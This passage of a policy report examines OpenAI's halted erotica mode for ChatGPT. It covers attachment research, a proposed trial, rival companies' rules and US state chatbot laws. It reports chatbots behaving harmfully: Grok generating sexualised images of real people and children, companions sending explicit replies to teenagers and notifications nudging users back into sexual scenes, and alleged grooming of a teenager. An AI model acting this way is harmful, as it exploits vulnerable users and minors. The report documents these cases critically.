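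Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained both. The survey also grouped all kinds of companionship together, so a teenager who asked a chatbot for company during a dull weekend may count the same as someone with an AI girlfriend. In most countries, young people rated these relationships as middling. Many of them were under 18 and would not have been allowed to use adult mode.

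The British trial is better evidence about ordinary adults, because its participants resembled the general population. They too showed signs of wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, so mild attachment is not confined to people with existing problems. But their mental health did not measurably suffer, so the trial does not support the claim that chatbots harm psychologically healthy adults.

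Some people seem more susceptible than others. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who had already used companion chatbots were more dependent at the end of the month, and those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, suggests that a chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, which would explain why some users flourish and others get worse. But people are poor judges of what has changed them, and the study had no comparison group.

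OpenAI could not use the evidence on vulnerability to screen out everyone at risk. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes a US study of young adults by Willoughby and colleagues that did not find romantic use concentrated in any identifiable demographic group. People also become vulnerable later. A user who is happily married when switching on adult mode may be divorced, unemployed or ill a year later and still have access to the same chatbot.

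The suicide cases raise the most serious possibility, which one council member summed up as a "sexy suicide coach". Megan Garcia told Congress that chatbots had exploited and sexually groomed her son Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he died. She accused the company behind them of making its systems seem human to keep him engaged. Another mother, who testified anonymously, said her teenage son's mental health had collapsed after months of late-night conversations with similar chatbots and that he was now in residential treatment (Fortune, 2025).

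These are allegations by grieving or frightened parents about what happened to minors. The Raine family's claims against OpenAI are also allegations, and they don't concern erotica. Such cases can show that extreme attachment is possible and that a chatbot responded badly to a person in crisis, since chat logs may record the exchange in detail. Researchers can also learn from these cases what to look for.

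Individual stories can't show how often this happens, or whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. About 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, some 80,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and many of them would have confided in it. A chatbot could cause or prevent hundreds of deaths without noticeably changing that total. Still, even one case with strong evidence that the chatbot caused a death should worry a company.

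### The research OpenAI promised

When OpenAI promised its long-term research in March 2026, it named no researchers, budget, method or deadline. By early December 2026, it was not known to have published such a study or announced that one had begun. It may have begun work anyway, since companies often keep research private until it is finished, and eight months is a short time for long-term work.

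Munmun De Choudhury, a member of the Expert Council, has continued to work on the subject. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on detecting unhealthy reliance on AI companions, lists her connection with OpenAI in its conflict-of-interest statement. It names Google and the Huo Family Foundation as its funders, so it is probably not the research OpenAI promised. For teenagers, OpenAI has acted on attachment without waiting for long-term findings, by making ChatGPT for Teens behave less like a friend.

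A study that answered the question would need to separate erotica from romance. Researchers could randomly give consenting adults one of four versions of the same chatbot:

| | Separate stories, with new characters each time | One continuing partner who remembers the user |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes stop before they become explicit | Version A | Version B |
| Scenes may be explicit | Version C | Version D |

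Comparing A with C, and B with D, would show what explicit scenes add. Comparing A with B would show the effect of a continuing partner without explicit scenes. Another group with no chatbot would provide the baseline that the OpenAI and MIT trial lacked. The researchers would follow everyone for at least six months and record hours of use, time spent with other people, sleep and relationships, as well as questionnaire scores. They would also measure loneliness and mental health at the start to see whether people who began well came to harm.

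The trial would have to be large. Suppose that 25 percent of people with a non-explicit version developed early signs of dependence and that explicit scenes raised this to 29 percent, about as large an effect as warmth had in the British trial. Researchers would need around 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If they lost the same share of participants as Zhang and colleagues did over a year, they would have to start with more than 5,000 in each. If the outcome were attachment as rare as OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent, they would need about 16,000 people per group at the end of the trial, even if erotica doubled the risk. Few universities could recruit that many, but OpenAI could invite its own users.

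The ethical problems are harder than the statistical ones. Researchers would be giving people something that the company's own advisers believe could harm them. They could recruit only adults who already have erotic chats elsewhere, so that the trial introduces nobody to the practice, but those adults may already be attached to a chatbot. An ethics board would probably also exclude anyone who had recently been suicidal. That would protect those people, but researchers would then learn little about the users the council feared for most.

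Ending the trial could also do harm, since participants would lose a partner they had talked to for months. To soften this, the researchers could phase out access to the chatbot gradually. The researchers would also hold thousands of people's sexual fantasies, linked to records of their mental health. Automated classifiers like those in OpenAI's earlier analysis would limit how much anyone had to read, but a leak would still be disastrous.

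A smaller experiment would avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could find adults who already have erotic chats and ask a random half of them to keep using their chatbot without the sex for a month, much as Zhao and colleagues asked people to give up AI. This would expose nobody to anything new, and OpenAI wouldn't have to build a product first. The experiment would mostly measure what happens when attached users stop, so it couldn't show how new users become dependent. But it could show within a few months whether erotica makes much difference to people who already use it.

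OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result. Several researchers on its trial with MIT were its employees, which gave them access to data that outsiders couldn't get. For a decision about adult mode, the findings would be more credible if an independent team held the data and could publish without the company's approval. OpenAI would also need to state in advance how much added dependence it would accept, which it has not done. Otherwise it could treat almost any small effect as a reason to launch or to keep waiting.

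## Whether restraint by one company matters when rivals allow sexual chats

If ChatGPT refuses a sexual chat, the user can try another app. If erotic chats harm some people, OpenAI's halt protects only those who don't go elsewhere, and it may send others to services with weaker safeguards. How many people do each depends on what rivals offer, what the law allows, and how readily people switch.

### What rivals allow

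Most of the large AI companies don't offer erotica. The main exception is Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok has animated companions that flirt and undress. Companies often revise their terms, so the table includes dates of rules and statements in brackets.

| Company | Erotic text | Sexual images | Age limit or check | Main change in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (Grok) | Yes, including role-play with companions | Nudity of imaginary adults | Explicit replies reached teenagers' accounts in tests | Added companions in 2025 and an "R-rated" standard for images in March 2026 |
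| Meta | Romantic role-play with adults (August 2025) | No | Blocks romantic chats with teenagers | Removed rules that allowed "sensual" chats with children |
| Google | No, with exceptions such as art and education (December 2024) | No, with the same exceptions | No erotic setting to guard | Lobbied on state chatbot laws |
| Anthropic | No (September 2025) | No (September 2025) | Adults only | Negotiated its way out of California's newest chatbot law |
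| Microsoft | No (October 2025) | No (October 2025) | No erotic setting to guard | Publicly refused to build erotic chatbots |
| Character.AI | Romance is common, but the rules bar pornography | No | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Restricted minors in late 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 |
| Replika | Yes, for some adults | Pictures of the companion; limits on nudity unclear | Adults only | Received a €5 million fine in Italy |
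| Nomi | Yes | Pictures of the companion; limits on nudity unclear | Adults only | Defended uncensored chat in early 2025 |

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, gave the plainest refusal nine days after Altman's announcement. "That's just not a service we're going to provide," he told a conference in California, according to Fortune (2025). He said the trend towards "simulated erotica" could be "very dangerous". Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman* quotes a similar promise that the company will "never build a sex robot". But Suleyman also said "Other companies will build that", so he evidently didn't expect Microsoft's refusal to keep such products off the market. Microsoft lost little by refusing, since it was a major backer of OpenAI and stood to gain from whatever adult mode earned.

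Grok's companions go well beyond what OpenAI is known to have planned. Common Sense Media (2026) found that they took part in explicit role-play and that the app rewarded repeat use with relationship levels and with "streaks" that unlocked special clothing. It also sent push notifications inviting users to continue a sexual scene. After long use, even the companions made for teenagers began replying to teenagers' accounts with explicit content in the adult characters' voices. An adult who leaves ChatGPT for Grok to get one erotic story may therefore end up using a product much more likely to foster dependence.

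### Grok's sexualised images

The worst scandal of this period involved pictures of real people, which adult mode would not have produced. Around the turn of 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, uploaded photographs of people, including children, and asked Grok to undress them. Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing even though its rules prohibit sexualising children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026).

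The Decoder cites deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate that Grok was making about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at three million, including more than 20,000 depicting children, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Grok would have needed a little under three weeks to make three million images at Oh's rate, so the estimates are similar in scale, though neither is a full count.

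Governments reacted within days. On 2 January the French government described some of the content as "clearly illegal" and flagged a possible breach of European Union law. Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission opened formal investigations later that month, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating what he called an "avalanche" of deepfakes.

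xAI retreated in steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, but people could still make pictures without a subscription in the separate Grok app, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Five days later X announced two further restrictions, which DW quotes. The first stopped the Grok account from editing photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, and it applied to every user. The second stopped Grok from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

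xAI stayed permissive about people who don't exist. "If it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine," Musk wrote on 12 March 2026 about the company's image and video generator. Netflix Junkie's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is at Par With ‘R-Rated’ Movie Standards*, an entertainment site's article, quotes the post. Altman had used the same comparison for adult mode. Musk has also said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". In June, IBTimes UK reported that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still on the service.

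OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all refused to offer such material throughout, with no visible effect on xAI. According to The Decoder, xAI reacted only after massive political intervention. One company's restraint doesn't seem to embarrass a rival that advertises its lack of restraint, so if OpenAI's restraint has any value, it must be to its own users.

The episode also supports a practical argument for a strict rule. Some xAI workers told Business Insider that they had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material in their work. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told the outlet that a company without a hard line will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". OpenAI's engineers reportedly had the same difficulty with text.

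### Meta's internal rules on chats with children

Meta's rules became a scandal because the public had not known about them. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal document of more than 200 pages on acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The document allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it. The company confirmed the document was genuine, removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called them errors inconsistent with its policies.

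That explanation is hard to accept in full, because several departments had reviewed the text. But an approved rule isn't evidence of how often such chats took place. Meta had changed course by October 2025 and was blocking its chatbots from inappropriate romantic conversations with teenagers, according to *California governor signs law to protect kids*, an Associated Press report in The Answer Detroit. It kept the rule that let chatbots role-play romance with adults.

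Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* lists the leak of Meta's chatbot rules, along with Adam Raine's death, among the events that drew public attention to California's first law on companion chatbots. The leak also shows why public access to a company's rules matters. Parents learned of Meta's rules only because they leaked, while anyone could follow OpenAI's changing position on erotica in the Model Spec.

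### Character.AI's restrictions and bankruptcy

Character.AI has gone further than its large rivals in restricting minors. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the death of her son Sewell Setzer, and other families also sued, some alleging that its chatbots had sent their children sexual content. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its characters, though they could still create one-off stories and videos. The company settled five of the cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

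Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward. It expected to complete a sale by the end of November or early December. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property. Investors had once valued Character.AI at $1 billion, and it now reported assets of $50 million to $100 million.

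This evidence doesn't prove that restraint ruins a company. The lawsuits came before the restriction and would have cost money without it. CNN also mentions competition from much larger chatbots, including ChatGPT. Character.AI has not published how many users it lost after barring minors from open-ended chat, or where they went.

In a filing about Character.AI's bankruptcy, forty state attorneys general pointed out that the company's limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The company held records of 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared an age under 18 (Rijo, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, 2026). In November, Oregon's attorney general announced that the court would appoint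 a monitor to review any sale of users' chats and personal data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026). OpenAI's halt is also voluntary, so a new strategy or chief executive could end it just as easily.

### What the law now requires

On 13 October 2025, the day before Altman promised erotica, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, the state's first law on companion chatbots, and vetoed AB 1064, which EPIC, a privacy group, says had more substantial limits. AB 1064 would have kept children away from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harms, including sexually explicit exchanges. Newsom objected that such a broad rule might effectively ban minors from using chatbots at all.

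SB 243 would hardly have affected adult mode. The law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers any AI system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. ChatGPT probably fits that definition, because the exemption for work tools covers only chatbots used solely for work. If a company knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit *visual* material or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. A written sex scene does neither unless it urges the reader to act. If age prediction had mistaken a 15-year-old for an adult, OpenAI could also have argued that it didn't know the user was a minor.

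Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, most of the law's duties have applied since 1 January 2026, and annual reports are due from July 2027. EPIC gives only the July 2027 date, which readers could easily mistake for the start of the whole law.

Other states moved quickly, and by September 2026 twelve had passed companion-chatbot laws. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

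| Measure | Status | What it requires on sexual or romantic chats |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law of 2025 | In force | No special protection for minors |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Limits on sexual images and on urging known minors to have sex |
| Hawaii's law | In force | Extra protections for minors |
| Laws in nine more states | Take effect in 2027 | Mostly reasonable measures to keep explicit content from minors; Rhode Island has no such rule |
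| New York's S9051B | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Bans sexual content and simulated emotional relationships for minors |
| California's Adam's Law | Signed in September 2026 | Liability for failing to prevent explicit content and romantic role-play with minors |
| The federal KIDS Act | Passed by the House only | Parental controls for chatbots |

None of these measures prohibits erotic chats with adults, but they make it more important to know who is an adult. In most of the twelve states, the protections apply when a company knows or has reason to know that the user is a minor. That could cover a user who tells the chatbot they are 13, as Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to estimate users' ages, although Georgia requires this only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach sexually explicit features. Connecticut comes closest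 to the bill Newsom vetoed because it forbids companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harms.

New York's second law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, would have the greatest effect on a revived adult mode. It lists twelve kinds of behaviour that chatbots must avoid with minors. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that companies can either remove these features in New York or establish that the person who wants them is an adult. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) concludes that everyone gets the child's version until proven an adult, and that the law's definition can cover general-purpose assistants. If that reading is right, OpenAI could no longer treat most New York users as adults by default and offer them erotica.

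California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, revives part of AB 1064 in a milder form. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent harmful replies to children, but need not withhold every chatbot that could produce them. They will get a user's age bracket through a signal from the device or app store, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. This requires less personal data than an ID check, but is only as accurate as the age someone entered when setting up the phone. New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January.

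OpenAI helped negotiate Adam's Law and supported the result, though it had opposed state regulation a year earlier. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part, and that Anthropic avoided the law's duties because it doesn't admit users under 18. Companies have mixed motives in such talks. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found technology companies trying to word state rules to exclude some of their key products. OpenAI also had less to lose from strict limits on romantic role-play after it put its own erotic product on hold.

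Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that many of these bills copy approaches that failed with social media, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. With nearly 100 state bills introduced, companies may also face conflicting rules, which is a reasonable concern. But parental controls don't help a child whose parents never set them up, or one who has a secret account.

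Congress has not settled the matter. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026, but several senators thought it too weak, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). In July two senators proposed a ban on romantic chatbot interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four child-safety proposals, some covering chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In November senators still hoped to attach online-safety measures to the annual defence bill, and a separate bill to let people sue over sexual deepfakes had passed the Senate in January but not the House, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).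 Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

Regulators have mostly acted on children and privacy. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry seeking information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI, though such an inquiry is not an accusation. Advocacy groups also sent the commission a complaint about Replika. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly over inadequate age checks. The authority's order two years earlier had led the company to remove erotic role-play. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) covers the complaint and the fine, as well as European rules requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI.

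### Whether users really go elsewhere

Renee DiResta's harm-reduction argument for letting OpenAI offer erotica with safeguards has become stronger since 2024. If a careful company stays out, the market goes to less careful ones, and the alternatives now include Grok's companions.

Some evidence suggests that permissive rules attract users. Storyboard18's *Grok NSFW backlash reignites debate over how far AI chatbots should go* reports that Grok's downloads and in-app spending jumped after xAI introduced its companions and a "spicy" video mode. But xAI had released a much stronger model, Grok 4, days before the companions, so some of the new users may have come for that. Download figures also don't show whether Grok displaced other chatbots, because new users may have added Grok to the ones they already used or may never have had a sexual chat before.

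The best evidence comes from age-check laws for ordinary pornography sites, which American states introduced at different times, allowing researchers to compare states. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Lang and colleagues found that Google searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for the largest one that didn't rose by about 48 percent. Searches for software that hides a user's location also rose. The percentages have different baselines, and searches don't measure visits, but many people evidently looked for a way round the restriction.

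Pornographic videos are easier to replace than chatbots, however, because video sites are much alike. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year has no substitute for it, which is partly why Replika's users grieved in 2023 instead of switching. People who only want a written scene are probably closer to the video audience. OpenAI's refusal does little to protect them, because they can move to Grok, Nomi or a model on their own computer in an evening.

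OpenAI's decision can't show whether one company's restraint matters, because ChatGPT never had an adult mode for users to lose. Some users may have left in disappointment after March 2026, but no published figures separate them from people who left for other reasons.

### Why ChatGPT's choice may still be different

The argument from displacement leaves out the people whom adult mode would have introduced to erotic chats, and a rough calculation shows how much they matter. Suppose that such chats harm a share *s* of users on ChatGPT and a larger share *r* on rival services. If *M* people move from rivals to ChatGPT and *N* people start who otherwise wouldn't have, the launch reduces total harm only when:

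M × (r − s) > N × s

If rivals were four times as harmful per user as ChatGPT, total harm would rise only if OpenAI attracted more than three new users for every one who switched from a rival.

ChatGPT's size makes that limit easy to exceed. If a tenth of the 29 million dating-chatbot users counted by Zilan Qian had moved, *M* would be 2.9 million. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million adult users had then tried erotic chats for the first time, *N* would be 16 million. That is between five and six newcomers for each person who moved, so rivals would have to be more than six times as harmful for the launch to reduce harm. Both percentages are invented, and many newcomers might read one story and never return, at little risk. Others might have discovered Grok a year later anyway. Even so, a small service could make the harm-reduction argument much more easily than ChatGPT, because people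 who use a small service have already gone looking for a companion.

The halt does more for teenagers who are merely curious about sexual chats than for determined ones, who will find them elsewhere. A minor whom ChatGPT's age check mistook for an adult would have found the adult setting in an app they already used. A teenager can also lie about their age on a companion site, but has to find the site first and perhaps hide it from a parent who would think nothing of seeing ChatGPT on a phone.

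ChatGPT's role as a general assistant matters for adults too. Someone may use it for both work and advice about their marriage, and with memory switched on it can draw on both. An erotic partner with that knowledge would be harder to give up than a character on a separate site, especially for someone who needs ChatGPT for their job and can't simply delete it, as a Replika user can. A separate app for erotica would reduce this problem, though more states' age-check laws would apply to it.

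OpenAI's critics can overstate its influence. Google and Microsoft might have felt pressure to follow if it had launched adult mode, but Microsoft refused while the launch still seemed certain, and Anthropic's ban predates Altman's announcement. Among the general assistants in the table, only Grok openly offers explicit role-play, so OpenAI is not alone in its restraint, contrary to what people who make the displacement argument tend to assume. An adult who wants explicit role-play has to deliberately choose Grok or a specialised app.

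Easy access to erotic chats elsewhere weakens both sides' arguments, because OpenAI's refusal to offer them prevents less harm and takes less freedom from adults. The refusal probably makes little difference to people already looking for such chats, but more to curious teenagers and to adults who would have drifted into them from an app they use every day. At ChatGPT's scale, even a small share of these teenagers and adults could outnumber everyone who leaves for Grok.

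If New York and the other states enforce the laws due in 2027 against every provider, teenagers will find it harder to get erotic chats from any large service, and OpenAI's competitors will gain less from careless age checks. OpenAI could then offer adults the feature with less risk to minors, but the laws would also have removed some of the careless services that adult mode was meant to draw people away from. The states would still have little control over models that anyone can download and run at home.
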